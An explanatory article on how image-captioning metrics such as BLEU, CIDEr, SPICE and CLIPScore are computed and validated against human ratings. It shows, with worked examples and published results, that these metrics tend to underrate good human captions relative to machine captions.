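# Do automatic captioning metrics stay valid as machine captions approach human quality?

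## What do captioning metrics measure, and what makes one valid?

Image captioning programs automatically write descriptions of images, which help blind people use pictures, among other things. The people who build these programs need to know whether a new one writes better captions than the last. Human judges can assess this, but they are slow and expensive, so most researchers use an automatic captioning metric. This is a program that compares a caption with the image, or with captions that people wrote, and returns a score.

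*Surveying the Landscape of Image Captioning Evaluation* (Berger, Stanovsky and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 314 papers on English image captioning and found 71 different metrics. Five of them (BLEU, ROUGE, METEOR, CIDEr and SPICE) account for most use. Only 94 of the papers, about 30 per cent, also had people evaluate the captions.

Researchers came to trust these metrics because their scores agreed with human ratings, but many of those ratings were of captions from systems far weaker than current ones. Whether the scores also agree with human ratings of captions as good as a careful person's depends on how each metric is calculated.

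### Where the human captions come from

Most metrics need human captions for comparison, and these usually come from COCO, a Microsoft dataset of everyday photographs from Flickr. For *Microsoft COCO Captions* (2015), Chen, Fang and colleagues paid workers on the crowdsourcing site Amazon Mechanical Turk to write five captions for each image. They told workers to describe all the important parts of the scene, leave out unimportant details, and use at least eight words. Workers were not to guess at the past or future or give people names. A typical caption is "A large bus sitting next to a very tall building."

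The team collected 40 captions for each of 5,000 test images, because many metrics agree better with human judgments when there are more captions to compare against. It also collected one extra caption for every test image and scored it as if a system had produced it. A candidate caption is the one being evaluated, and reference captions are the human captions it is compared with. A held-out human caption is one that evaluators remove from the references and score like a system's output.

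COCO's instructions reflect one of several ideas of what a good caption is. Berger and colleagues point out that a caption for a blind reader has to replace the image, while a newspaper caption adds something the reader cannot see in it. Most captioning research aims for captions that replace the image and describe it generically ("a pyramid") rather than specifically ("the Great Pyramid of Giza").

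### Counting shared words

BLEU, METEOR and ROUGE came to captioning from machine translation and text summarisation. All three are reference-based, meaning that they compare the candidate caption with reference captions and do not use the image. They make this comparison using n-grams, which are runs of n consecutive words.

BLEU mainly measures precision, the share of the candidate's n-grams that also occur in a reference. It caps how many times each n-gram can count, so a caption can't raise its score by repeating a word. BLEU-4 takes the geometric mean of precision for runs of one to four words, then applies a penalty if the candidates are shorter than the references. ROUGE-L uses the longest sequence of words that the candidate and reference share in the same order, with gaps allowed. It gives more weight to recall, the share of the reference that the candidate recovers. METEOR pairs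 up single words, accepts stems, synonyms and paraphrases as matches, and deducts points when the matches are split into many short pieces.

A simpler measure than any of these shows how counting words affects a caption's score. It is twice the number of distinct words that the candidate shares with one reference, divided by the sum of the number of distinct words in each. This is an F-score, the harmonic mean of precision and recall. For example, the reference "a brown dog runs across the wet sand" has eight distinct words.

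| Candidate | Distinct words | Shared with reference | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| a dog runs across the beach | 6 | 5 | 10/14 = 0.71 |
| a dog sprints along the shore | 6 | 3 | 6/14 = 0.43 |
| a brown horse runs across the wet sand | 8 | 7 | 14/16 = 0.88 |

The first two candidates describe the scene equally well, but one scores far below the other because its writer chose different words, and the caption with the wrong animal scores highest.

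Real metrics reduce this problem but don't eliminate it. In *Re-evaluating Automatic Metrics for Image Captioning*, Kilickaya, Erdem and colleagues (2016) scored a caption about a man in a life jacket in a small boat, then changed "man" to "guy" and "jacket" to "vest". BLEU fell from 0.45 to 0.20, METEOR from 0.28 to 0.17, and CIDEr, which can reach 10, from 2.19 to 0.65. More reference captions help, because another writer may have chosen the same word as the candidate caption.

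### CIDEr and SPICE

Vedantam, Zitnick and Parikh (2014), in *CIDEr*, designed a metric for captions in particular. Their starting point was consensus: a good candidate resembles what most people write about the image. CIDEr therefore gives more weight to n-grams that say something about this image and less to those that turn up everywhere. The weighting scheme is tf-idf (term frequency, inverse document frequency), which search engines also use. For an n-gram k in a caption s,

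weight(k, s) = (count of k in s ÷ count of all n-grams in s) × log(number of images ÷ number of images whose references contain k)

In a set of 1,000 images, a word that occurs in the references of every image gets log 1, which is zero. A word that occurs in the references of ten images gets log 100, about 4.6. The weights for all n-grams of one length form a vector g, and CIDEr takes the average cosine between the candidate's vector and the vector of each of the m references:

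CIDErₙ(c, S) = (1/m) Σⱼ cos(gₙ(c), gₙ(sⱼ))

CIDEr(c, S) = ¼ (CIDEr₁ + CIDEr₂ + CIDEr₃ + CIDEr₄)

The cosine is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when the captions have no weighted n-gram in common.

COCO's evaluation server uses a variant, CIDEr-D, that is harder to game. It limits the credit for repeated words and multiplies each comparison by exp(−d²/72), where d is the difference in length between candidate and reference. A candidate twelve words longer than a reference keeps about 14 per cent of its score against that reference, regardless of the extra words' content. CIDEr-D also multiplies the result by 10.

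SPICE compares the propositions in captions rather than their n-grams. Anderson, Fernando and colleagues (2016) observed in *SPICE* that two COCO captions of the same image, one about a metal pot of diced veggies and one about a pan of chopped vegetables, share no words, while captions of a girl on a tennis court and a giraffe in a field share the five words "standing on top of a". SPICE uses a parser to break each caption into propositions. "A young girl standing on top of a tennis court" yields six: there is a girl, she is young, she is standing, there is a court, it is a tennis court, and she is on top of it. SPICE pools the propositions from all the references and counts synonyms as matches. The score is the F-score between the candidate's propositions and the pool. If four of a candidate's six propositions match a pool of 20, precision is 0.67, recall is 0.20 and SPICE is 0.31.

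SPICE depends on its parser and ignores grammar and fluency, as Anderson and colleagues acknowledge. In the life-jacket test, changing two words lowered the SPICE score from 0.40 to zero, which Kilickaya and colleagues attribute to a parsing error or a missed synonym.

### Comparing the caption with the image

A person judging a caption looks at the picture. CLIPScore, from Hessel, Holtzman and colleagues (2021), in *CLIPScore*, does the nearest mechanical equivalent and needs no references, which makes it a reference-free metric. It relies on CLIP, a model that OpenAI trained on 400 million pairs of images and captions from the web. CLIP turns an image into a vector of 512 numbers and a text into another such vector. Its training pushed the vectors of true pairs together and those of mismatched pairs apart. With v for the image vector and c for the caption vector,

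CLIPScore(c, v) = 2.5 × max(cos(c, v), 0)

The factor 2.5 makes the scores easier to read. In practice the cosines run from about 0 to 0.4, and multiplying by 2.5 stretches them to roughly 0 to 1. This doesn't change which caption ranks higher.

The scaling factor of 2.5 does matter in RefCLIPScore, the version used when references exist. RefCLIPScore is the harmonic mean of CLIPScore and the highest cosine between the candidate's vector and any reference's vector, and the scaling gives the two parts roughly equal weight. For example, a candidate with an image cosine of 0.30 has a CLIPScore of 0.75. If its cosine with the closest reference is 0.85, its RefCLIPScore is 0.80.

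### Metrics trained on ratings, and models as judges

Learned metrics start with vectors like those from CLIP, which was not designed to grade captions, and add training on human ratings. Polos (Wada, Kaneda and colleagues, 2024) uses CLIP and a language model to turn the image, the candidate caption and the reference captions into vectors. It computes the differences and products between the candidate's vectors and the others, then passes them to a small neural network that outputs a score between 0 and 1. Training adjusts the network to reduce the squared difference between that score and the human rating. When there are several references, Polos keeps the highest score. Two later metrics, DENEB and Pearl, are also trained to match human scores.

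A model judge is a general vision-language model prompted to rate a caption or choose between two. *Image Captioning Evaluation in the Age of Multimodal LLMs* (Sarto, Cornia and Cucchiara, 2025) describes two early metrics that take a similar approach. CLAIR gives a language model the candidate and the references, but not the image. FLEUR gives a vision-language model the image and can work without references.

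*Do learned image captioning metrics generalize?* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests judge models that receive a short prompt asking them to rate a caption from 0 (does not describe the image at all) to 9 (describes it accurately and clearly). The score is the average of the ten digits, weighted by the probability the model assigns to each, divided by 9. For example, a model that puts 60 per cent on 8 and 40 per cent on 7 gives a score of 7.6 ÷ 9, or 0.84. Using only the digit the model prints would produce many ties.

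Captioning metrics therefore measure different things. N-gram metrics measure how closely a caption's wording matches a few sentences written by crowdworkers, and SPICE measures how closely its content matches those sentences. CLIPScore measures how strongly the caption and image are associated, based on what CLIP learned from web data. Learned metrics predict the rating a person would give, while a judge model rates the caption itself. None of these measures quality directly, so each needs to be tested against human judgments.

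### How researchers test a metric against people

Researchers usually test a metric by collecting human ratings of a set of captions, running the metric on the same captions, and computing how well the two sets of scores agree. At caption level, they check whether the metric ranks individual captions as people do. At system level, they first average the scores for each captioning system, then check whether the metric ranks the systems as people do.

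Three statistics do most of the work. Suppose people rate five captions from 1 to 5, and a metric scores them as follows.

| Caption | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human rating | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Metric score | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.6 |

Pearson correlation measures how closely the points follow a straight line, from −1 to 1. Here it is 0.81.

Kendall's tau uses only the order of the captions. The five captions form ten pairs. The metric orders eight pairs as people do and gets two wrong (it puts C and D above E), so tau is (8 − 2) ÷ 10, or 0.60. Many papers multiply tau by 100 and would report this as 60.

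AUC, the area under the ROC curve, applies when captions are classed as good or bad. It is the chance that the metric scores a randomly chosen good caption above a randomly chosen bad one. Random scoring gives an AUC of 0.5. If ratings of 4 and 5 count as good, there are six good–bad pairs. The metric scores the good caption higher in five of them, so its AUC is 5/6, or about 0.83.

Anderson and colleagues used Pearson correlation for systems and Kendall correlation for captions, following practice in machine translation. With only a dozen or so systems, some of them nearly level, a small change in scores can swap two neighbours and change a rank correlation abruptly, while Pearson correlation changes gradually.

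A metric's apparent validity can depend on whether it is tested on individual captions or whole systems. On a set of rated captions called Flickr8k, Anderson and colleagues found a caption-level tau of 0.45 for SPICE and 0.44 for CIDEr, compared with 0.73 between two human raters. For the system-level test, they used the 15 competing systems from the 2015 COCO captioning challenge, plus a set of human captions. The human measure was the share of a system's captions that people judged at least as good as a human one. Its Pearson correlation was 0.88 with SPICE and 0.43 with CIDEr. Averaging over a thousand captions cancels a metric's random errors but not those that recur throughout one system's output, such as a penalty on that system's style. A metric with many of these recurring errors will score whole systems wrongly.

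System-level results rest on few data points, though. Hessel and colleagues could use outputs from only twelve of the challenge entries, two of them identical. They warned that with so few, researchers who try enough variants of a metric can find one that correlates highly by chance, and concluded that this test "has likely outlived its utility" for fine comparisons between metrics.

Caption-level correlations have a different weakness, which is that they depend on how researchers handle ties, multiple ratings and references. Ratings on a short scale produce many ties, and two common versions of tau, tau-b and tau-c, treat ties differently. Flickr8k has three ratings per caption. When Hessel and colleagues entered each rating separately, SPICE's correlation was 44.9, and averaging the three ratings first raised it to 52.9. In another dataset, Composite, some of the captions being scored are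 also references. Leaving such a caption among the references while scoring it raised CIDEr's correlation from 38 to 52. Two papers can therefore report different correlations for the same metric on the same dataset without either making a calculation error.

### Whose captions people rated

Nearly all the evidence that metrics agree with people comes from a few rating sets. The last column gives the share of entries with the lowest possible score, as Zhang and colleagues counted it.

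| Set | Captions that people rated | Scale | Lowest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flickr8k-Expert | Human captions, often written for a different image | 1 to 4 | 58% |
| Composite | For each image, one human reference caption and two captions from models of about 2015 | 1 to 5 | 28% |
| Polaris (test part) | Output of ten captioning models | Five levels | 24% |
| Nebula (test part) | Typically model output | Five levels | 26% |
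| Spica (test part) | Typically model output | Five levels | 26% |

The captions in Flickr8k-Expert were all written by people, but an image retrieval system matched them to the photographs. More than half of the ratings are a 1, meaning that the caption has nothing to do with the image. A metric can therefore do well by giving low scores to obvious mismatches, such as a sentence about a surfer paired with a picture of a dog. Ranking two accurate human captions of the same picture requires much finer distinctions, and it contributes little to the metric's score on this dataset.

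The three newer datasets were built to train learned metrics as well as test them. For Polaris, Wada and colleagues gathered 131,020 judgements from 550 raters, with an average of about eight raters per caption. The ten captioning models range from Show, Attend and Tell (2015) to BLIP-2 (2023). The paper's introduction also mentions captions collected from humans, but its description of the dataset names only the models. Nebula, released with the metric DENEB, expands Polaris to about three times as many images. Spica was released with the metric Pearl. The three datasets share many judgements, so a metric's agreement with human raters on one does not independently confirm its agreement on another.

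Fewer datasets contain careful ratings of both good human captions and machine captions for the same image. One is THumB, in which annotators used a written rubric to score one human and four machine captions for each of 500 COCO images.

### Validity depends on the captions and the purpose

A metric is valid to the degree that its scores support the conclusion drawn from them. For captioning metrics, that conclusion is nearly always that one caption, or one system, is better than another. A metric can give perfectly repeatable scores and still not support that conclusion. Because "better" depends on what the caption is for, a metric may be valid for one purpose but not another.

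Vedantam and colleagues, for example, tested CIDEr against the judgments of people who saw a human-written reference caption and two candidates, but not the image, and chose the candidate more similar to the reference. Agreement with those choices is stronger evidence that CIDEr measures similarity to human captions than that it measures quality. CIDEr's designers made this distinction themselves: "What humans like often does not correspond to what is human-like."

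Hessel and colleagues found that CLIPScore's agreement with human judgments varied widely across types of caption. For descriptions that Twitter users attach to images for blind readers, its tau with expert ratings was 48.4, compared with 15 for the best purely reference-based metric, which used the tweet's text as the reference. For news captions, annotators chose which of two machine captions was closer to the published one. METEOR matched their choice 93 per cent of the time and CLIPScore 65 per cent. News captions name people and events that the picture alone cannot confirm. For captions meant to be engaging, CLIPScore agreed with people 57 per cent of the time, the same as a rule that picks the longer caption.

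A change in caption quality can affect a metric's validity as much as a change in the captions' purpose. If systems improved until none wrote anything as bad as A or B, only C, D and E from the earlier example would remain. The metric would give these three the same scores as before, but its Pearson correlation would fall from 0.81 to −0.50, tau from 0.60 to −0.33, and AUC from 0.83 to 0.50, because it had only succeeded at separating bad captions from decent ones. Three captions are too few to show anything about real metrics, but the same effect can occur in much larger sets.

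Published results also move with the set. These are values of tau, times 100, from the survey by Sarto and colleagues.

| Metric | Flickr8k-Expert | Composite | Polaris | Nebula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU-4 | 30.8 | 30.6 | 46.3 | 40.4 |
| CIDEr | 43.9 | 37.7 | 52.1 | 48.1 |
| SPICE | 44.9 | 40.3 | 51.0 | 44.0 |
| CLIPScore | 51.2 | 53.8 | 52.3 | 46.9 |
| Polos | 56.4 | 57.6 | 57.8 | 53.9 |

On Composite, CLIPScore leads CIDEr by 16 points. On Polaris the two are level, and on Nebula CIDEr leads by one point. The one-point lead may be chance, but the loss of CLIPScore's 16-point lead is too large to be. The datasets differ in raters, rating scales and images as well as captions, so the table cannot show which difference is responsible. Noisier ratings alone would not explain the loss, since they would tend to lower both metrics' results together.

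CLIPScore is much the better metric on Composite, but that result alone doesn't establish that it is better in general. A metric's correlation with human judgement depends on the population of captions being scored, so it can change when that population changes.

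## Do metrics that rank machine captions well also rank human captions well?

One test is to mix human captions with machine captions, have people rate them all, and check whether a metric's scores still agree with the ratings. COCO's evaluation server made this possible early on by scoring held-out human captions alongside the systems' output.

### The 2015 COCO challenge

The Microsoft captioning system described in *From Captions to Visual Concepts and Back* (2014) was an early sign that metrics can underrate human captions. On the COCO server, it scored 29.1 on BLEU-4, while the human captions scored 21.7. It matched or beat the human captions on 12 of the server's 14 scores. Yet people judged its captions to be as good as or better than a human caption only 34 per cent of the time.

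The 2015 COCO challenge included a much larger human evaluation. According to Anderson and colleagues, workers gave 255,000 judgements on five questions about the 15 systems, the human captions and a set of random captions. In *Show and Tell*, Vinyals, Toshev and colleagues (2016) published the results for the leading entries, including their own from Google, which tied for first place with Microsoft's. Metric scores here are multiplied by 100 and use five reference captions per image.

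| Measure | Human captions | Google's system |
|---|---|---|
| Judged as good as a human caption, or better | 63.8% | 27.3% |
| Judges took the caption for a human one | 67.5% | 31.7% |
| Correctness, 1 to 5 | 4.84 | 4.11 |
| Detail, 1 to 5 | 3.43 | 2.74 |
| CIDEr | 85.4 | 94.3 |
| METEOR | 25.2 | 25.4 |
| ROUGE-L | 48.4 | 53.0 |
| BLEU-4 | 21.7 | 30.9 |

People favoured the human captions by a wide margin on every question. All four metrics ranked Google's system higher, and the human captions came eighth on CIDEr.

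On COCO development images, the first version of Google's captioning system had a CIDEr of 85.5, level with human captions at 85.4. After the team tuned it for the competition, partly by choosing settings that raised CIDEr, it reached 99.8. The tuning appeared to improve the captions in a sample of 20 images that Vinyals and colleagues examined, but judges still rated the system's captions far below human ones.

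More references helped the human captions somewhat. With 40 references per image instead of five, they ranked third out of 16 on METEOR and sixth on CIDEr, but still only 11th on ROUGE-L and 13th on BLEU-4.

SPICE was the exception. When Anderson and colleagues ran it on the competition entries, again with 40 references, the human captions came first, with 7.4 against 6.4 for the best system. This result accounts for much of SPICE's high system-level correlation with human judgement. The human captions scored 63.8 per cent on the judges' main question and no system scored above 27.3, so a Pearson correlation across all 16 entries depends heavily on where a metric places the human captions. CIDEr placed them seventh, and its correlation was half as high as SPICE's.

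### Weak systems had hidden the problem

A few years earlier, the same metrics distinguished human captions from machine captions quite well. PASCAL-50S, the dataset that Vedantam and colleagues built to test CIDEr, includes pairs of one human and one machine caption, with the machine captions taken from five systems published between 2010 and 2013. Anderson and colleagues report that, with five references, METEOR scored the caption that people chose at least as high as the other one in 94 per cent of these pairs. CIDEr did so in 91 per cent and SPICE in 88 per cent.

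These figures slightly overstate how well the metrics perform, because people judged similarity to a reference rather than quality. Even so, the contrast with 2015 is large. A metric can separate human captions from poor machine captions and still fail to separate them from decent ones.

A metric trained to recognise human captions did no better than METEOR on these pairs. In *LCEval*, Sharif, White and colleagues (2020) trained a small neural network to tell human captions from machine ones, using features such as shared words and SPICE scores. It matched people's judgements on 90 per cent of the human–machine pairs, while METEOR matched them on 95 per cent in the same test.

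The 2015 result also held for later systems. *Curious Case of Language Generation Evaluation Metrics* (2020) scored each of COCO's five human captions per image against the other four and averaged the scores. The human captions generally scored lower than those of a 2018 captioning system. The same was true of video captions and translations, except that human text scored slightly higher than the systems' output on METEOR and CIDEr for English video captions and one translation test set.

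### How THumB rated captions

By 2021, the human captions ranked 250th on COCO's leaderboard, which orders entries by CIDEr, and some people claimed that machines had surpassed humans at captioning. *Transparent Human Evaluation for Image Captioning* (Kasai, Sakaguchi and colleagues, 2021) checked those claims with much more careful ratings, named THumB (Transparent Human Benchmark). The ratings covered 500 random images from a standard COCO test set, each with one human caption and the captions from four systems. The systems were Up-Down (2018), Unified-VLP (2020), and two sizes of VinVL (2021).

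Raters give each caption two main scores from 1 to 5. Precision measures the caption's accuracy, and recall measures how much of the image's important content it covers. For an image of an otter on the sand with two frisbees, Up-Down's caption was "A dog playing with a frisbee on the ground." It scored 4 for recall and 3 for precision, because the animal and the number of frisbees are wrong. Raters mentally correct such errors before judging recall, so a caption doesn't lose points twice for one mistake. A caption like "there is something on something" would get 5 for precision and 1 for recall.

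The total is the average of the two scores minus any penalties:

- **Fluency:** 0.1 for a slip that software could easily fix, such as "a otter", and 0.5 or more for a broken or ambiguous sentence.
- **Conciseness:** 0.5 for a caption that piles up needless detail.
- **Inclusive language:** 0.5 for a subjective remark about someone's appearance, and 2 for something worse.

VinVL-base described the otter picture correctly but wrote "a otter", so with 5 for precision and 4 for recall its total was 4.4.

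Four of the paper's authors did all the rating. They developed the rubric on the captions for 50 images, then rated the rest. They shuffled each image's captions so that raters didn't know which system or person had written each one. One author scored all five captions, and a second checked the scores and changed any that seemed wrong. Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement that corrects for chance and equals 1 when agreement is perfect, was 0.86 for precision and 0.82 for recall. These values are high, but the second rater started from the first rater's scores, so two people working separately would probably agree less. A third author later went over 100 of the captions and changed nothing.

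### People put the human captions first, and most metrics did not

The table gives averages over the 500 images. For each image, the reference-based metrics all used the same four references, which were the remaining human captions. BERTScore matches words in the candidate and reference using vectors from a language model, so related words count as similar.

| | Human | VinVL-large | VinVL-base | Unified-VLP | Up-Down |
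|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Ratings** | | | | | |
| Precision | 4.82 | 4.54 | 4.47 | 4.35 | 4.29 |
| Recall | 4.35 | 3.97 | 3.95 | 3.77 | 3.50 |
| Total | 4.56 | 4.25 | 4.21 | 4.06 | 3.88 |
| **Metrics** | | | | | |
| BLEU-4 | 26.2 | 33.3 | 32.3 | 31.6 | 28.4 |
| ROUGE-L | 50.4 | 56.5 | 55.9 | 55.8 | 52.2 |
| BERTScore | 0.938 | 0.946 | 0.945 | 0.945 | 0.939 |
| SPICE | 23.7 | 26.4 | 25.6 | 24.3 | 21.0 |
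| CIDEr | 111.5 | 141.8 | 138.4 | 128.5 | 110.7 |
| CLIPScore | 0.791 | 0.784 | 0.779 | 0.771 | 0.746 |
| RefCLIPScore | 0.834 | 0.834 | 0.830 | 0.821 | 0.803 |

Every metric ranks the four systems in the same order as the raters did, apart from one tie in BERTScore, so a test on the machine captions alone would have shown nothing wrong with the rankings. But BLEU, ROUGE-L and BERTScore rank the human captions last, and SPICE and CIDEr rank them second to last. The raters ranked them first by 0.31 points, well outside the margin of error of about 0.04 on each total.

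CIDEr gave the human captions and Up-Down's captions almost the same score, 111.5 and 110.7, but the raters scored them 0.68 points apart, the widest gap in the study.

The metrics that use the image did slightly better. Human captions scored highest on CLIPScore, at 0.791 against 0.784 for VinVL-large, and tied with VinVL-large on RefCLIPScore. But their CLIPScore lead is much smaller than the ratings imply. From Up-Down to VinVL-large, the rating rises by 0.37 and CLIPScore by 0.038. At that rate, the human captions' 0.31-point rating advantage should correspond to a CLIPScore lead of about 0.032, rather than 0.007.

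The human captions' advantage was largest in recall. For a picture of a fire hydrant spraying water across a street, two machine captions were accurate but left out the rainbow in the spray, and each got 3 for recall. The human caption mentioned the rainbow and got 5. But its CIDEr score was 120.5, while the machine captions, which differ only in using "spewing" or "spraying", scored 139.2 and 205.2. Wording that few other people choose lowers a reference-based score, even when it describes something important.

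SPICE, the only metric that ranked human captions first in 2015, ranked them fourth of five here. Better captioning systems are the obvious explanation, but the number of references also fell from 40 to four. A detail that only one person in twenty mentions is more likely to earn credit with 40 references than with four. The effects of these two changes can't be separated using these two studies alone.

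### How far the THumB result can be trusted

Developers had trained three of the four systems directly to raise their CIDEr scores, which could inflate those scores without making the captions better. The version of Up-Down in the study had no such training. Its CIDEr score was the lowest of the four, but it still roughly equalled that of human captions that were clearly better, and Up-Down outscored those captions on BLEU and ROUGE-L. CIDEr training may therefore explain part of VinVL's lead over people, but it doesn't fully explain why the metrics failed to rank the better human captions higher.

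Kasai and colleagues also removed some bad human captions. Some of COCO's workers had apparently padded their captions to the eight-word minimum with phrases like "very nice". When a human caption would have scored below 4.0 in total, the team drew another human caption for the same image, which happened for 13 per cent of the images. The human score of 4.56 is therefore an estimate for people who make a reasonable effort, and the average COCO caption would score lower. Without this step, the human lead would have disappeared only if the rejected captions had averaged about 2.2. That seems unlikely, because raters gave a score nearly that low, 2, to "Two men standing in a room" for a picture of one man next to a clothed dummy.

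The raters also designed the rubric, and another group might give coverage less weight or penalize clumsy English more heavily. But the human captions scored higher on both precision and recall, so changing the relative weight of those two scores wouldn't reverse the result. They had the best precision and the best recall for 327 of the 500 images, counting ties, compared with 180 for VinVL-large. Fluency could hardly change the order either, because its average penalty across all the captions was 0.01.

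The larger uncertainty is how far the result extends beyond this study, which covers one dataset of everyday photographs with short English captions. Conciseness penalties applied to only two captions, both human, so THumB provides almost no evidence about long descriptions, where a good writer must also choose what to leave out. The four systems date from 2018 to 2021 and are now obsolete. The study shows that metrics undervalued good human captions relative to those systems, but it can't show whether current systems write better captions than COCO's workers did.

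### Agreement on individual captions

System averages provide only five data points, so Kasai and colleagues also calculated Pearson correlations between each metric and the total rating across individual captions. They did this first for the 2,000 machine captions, then with the 500 human captions added.

| Metric | Machine captions only | With human captions |
|---|---|---|
| RefCLIPScore | 0.44 | 0.41 |
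| RefCLIPScore without the image | 0.41 | 0.34 |
| CLIPScore | 0.32 | 0.32 |
| CIDEr | 0.33 | 0.23 |
| BERTScore | 0.33 | 0.21 |
| SPICE | 0.30 | 0.21 |
| ROUGE-L | 0.31 | 0.18 |
| BLEU | 0.25 | 0.13 |

The human captions make up only a fifth of the second set, but adding them halves BLEU's correlation and lowers those of CIDEr, SPICE and BERTScore by about a third. CIDEr and CLIPScore are practically tied on machine captions, but CLIPScore leads by 0.09 when the human captions are included. The margin of error on the second column is about ±0.05.

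None of the correlations is high, even for machine captions alone. The metrics still ordered the four systems correctly because averaging over 500 images reduces random errors, but averaging does not reduce a bias against human captions.

CLIPScore and the reference-based metrics also respond to different qualities in a caption. With human captions included, CLIPScore correlated more with recall (0.28) than with precision (0.17), while RefCLIPScore without the image correlated more with precision (0.37) than with recall (0.11). Comparing a caption with the image seems to help a metric reward details that the references lack, but comparing it with references is better for detecting mistakes.

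Some later metric papers report results both with and without the human captions. *InfoMetIC* (2023) presents a reference-free metric that correlates better than CLIPScore with THumB's total score. In *Vision Language Model-based Caption Evaluation Method Leveraging Visual Context Extraction* (2024), the correlation for a vision-language model that used the references fell from 0.40 on machine captions to 0.38 when human captions were added, a much smaller drop than CIDEr's. The captions in Polaris, Nebula and Spica are typically machine-generated, so a high correlation on these datasets doesn't show how a metric would score human captions.

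### Measuring how much metrics overrate machines

A drop in correlation shows that something goes wrong when human captions enter the set, but it doesn't measure how strongly a metric favours machines. The same team estimated this in a follow-up. Kasai, Sakaguchi and colleagues (2021), in *Bidimensional Leaderboards*, proposed a leaderboard that ranks metrics as well as systems, and used a statistical model to compare how each metric scores human and machine text of equal quality:

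metric score = β₀ × machine + β₁ × human rating + image effect + random error

Here "machine" is 1 if a system wrote the caption and 0 if a person did. The image effect accounts for some images producing higher scores than others, whoever writes the caption. This is a mixed-effects model because it combines fixed coefficients (the two βs) with an effect that varies randomly from image to image.

A positive coefficient β₀ means that a metric scores machine captions higher than their human ratings justify. If raters give 4.5 to both a human caption and a machine caption of the same image, a fair metric would, on average, score them equally, and β₀ would be zero. The team put all the metrics on a common scale, so β₀ is in standard deviations of the metric's score.

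For the COCO captions, β₀ was 0.43 for CIDEr, meaning a machine caption scored 0.43 standard deviations higher than a human caption that people rated equally. Among the other reference-based metrics, β₀ was similar for BERTScore (0.45), ROUGE-L (0.44) and BLEU (0.39), and somewhat lower for METEOR (0.32) and SPICE (0.25). It was only 0.09 for RefCLIPScore, though still distinguishable from zero. For CLIPScore it was −0.04, with a margin of error of 0.05, so CLIPScore was neutral between machine and human captions.

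Errors in the human ratings are unlikely to have produced the positive values. Noisy ratings would make β₁ too small, so the model would predict scores that are too low for the highly rated human captions. That would lower β₀, so the true bias may be somewhat larger than these estimates.

However, a metric with a neutral β₀ isn't necessarily valid. A metric that returned random numbers would also have a β₀ of zero, because it would favour neither human nor machine captions. CLIPScore is much better than random, but its correlation with individual ratings is only 0.32. The model therefore predicts only slightly higher CLIPScores for good captions, and the human captions' tiny lead roughly matches that prediction. So CLIPScore shows little bias against human captions, even though it is a poor measure of how much better they are.

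These estimates describe the problem more precisely than the THumB results, but they do not independently confirm it because they come from the same captions and ratings.

### The same test on translations and summaries

The follow-up's other tasks, translation and summarisation, provide independent evidence. For translation, the team used news articles from a 2020 competition, translated from Chinese to English and from English to German. Professional translators had rated ten entries in each language pair, including top systems and human translations. The team scored one human translation as a candidate and used the other human translations as references. For summarisation, it used news stories from CNN and the Daily Mail, with expert ratings.

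The table gives β₀ for some of the metrics. COMET uses both the source text and reference translations, while COMET-QE and Prism-src use only the source.

| Metric | Chinese to English | English to German | Summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 0.62 | 0.33 | 0.37 |
| BERTScore | 0.52 | 0.43 | −0.04 |
| COMET | 0.27 | 0.08 | −0.17 |
| COMET-QE | 0.13 | −0.17 | 0.02 |
| Prism-src | 1.13 | 1.46 | – |

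In translation, nearly every metric overrated machine translations, BLEU more than COMET. The one clear exception was COMET-QE for English to German, which slightly favoured the human translation. Dropping the references does not by itself solve the problem, despite the results for COMET-QE and CLIPScore, because Prism-src also uses no references and was by far the most biased metric in both language pairs.

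The size of the bias also depends on whose translation is the candidate. Swapping the human translations' roles lowered BLEU's β₀ from 0.62 to 0.30 for Chinese to English, and from 0.33 to 0.23 for English to German. The direction of the bias stayed the same for almost all metrics, but its size on one set of human translations doesn't reliably predict its exact size on another.

The summaries show no consistent pattern. ROUGE-L, a standard metric for that task, overrated machines by 0.33, while COMET underrated them and BERTScore was close to neutral. TER, an edit-distance metric, strongly favoured the human text, at −0.58. However, the summaries provide little evidence about how metrics treat careful human writing, because the human text consisted of the highlights that accompany each news story, joined automatically. Some of these summaries contained web addresses or didn't read as connected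 prose.

### Ranking one human caption against another

All of these comparisons are between human text and machine text. THumB has only one rated human caption per image, so it can't show whether a metric can pick the better of two human captions. PASCAL-50S allows that test because some of its pairs are two human captions written for the image.

Anderson and colleagues reported that, with five references, BLEU-1 (which counts only single words) agreed with people on 65 per cent of pairs of correct human captions, METEOR on 64, SPICE on 63 and CIDEr on 62, where guessing would get 50. When one of the two human captions belonged to a different image, the same metrics were right 95 to 98 per cent of the time. Sharif and colleagues repeated the test and got lower figures for pairs of correct captions, from 54 per cent for BLEU-1 to 61 for METEOR, possibly because they drew different references.

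In Anderson and colleagues' test, the metrics did only slightly better on pairs of machine captions, at 60 to 68 per cent. The difficulty therefore arises whenever two captions are close in quality, whether people or machines wrote them. Even when people judged captions by their similarity to a reference, which is what these metrics measure, the metrics ranked the wrong human caption higher in more than a third of pairs.

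## Why do reference-based metrics give good human captions low scores?

People describe the same picture in different ways. A reference-based metric scores a caption by its similarity to captions other people wrote, so the most typical caption gets the highest score. Human captions can therefore score lower on average than those of a machine that always writes the typical caption, even when the human captions are better.

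### The consensus effect

Suppose people describe an image with caption c with probability p(c). Let S(c) be the average score of caption c when the references come from randomly chosen people. A held-out human caption is also a random draw from p, so

average human score = Σ p(c) S(c) ≤ max S(c)

because a weighted average can't exceed the largest value in it. The caption with the largest S therefore scores at least as high as people do on average.

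For example, suppose people write descriptions A, B and C with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and a metric gives 1 point for matching a single reference and 0 otherwise. A machine that always writes A scores 0.5 on average, while a person scores 0.5² + 0.3² + 0.2² = 0.38.

The machine outscores people even though people also write every caption it produces. Whether its captions are better depends on how judges would rate each one, and the metric doesn't use that information. If judges would rate A at 3 out of 5, B at 4 and C at 5, the machine averages 3.0 and people average 3.7. If they would rate A at 5, B at 4 and C at 3, the machine averages 5.0 and people average 4.3. The metric gives the machine 0.50 and people 0.38 in both cases, so beating the human score doesn't show that a machine's captions are better.

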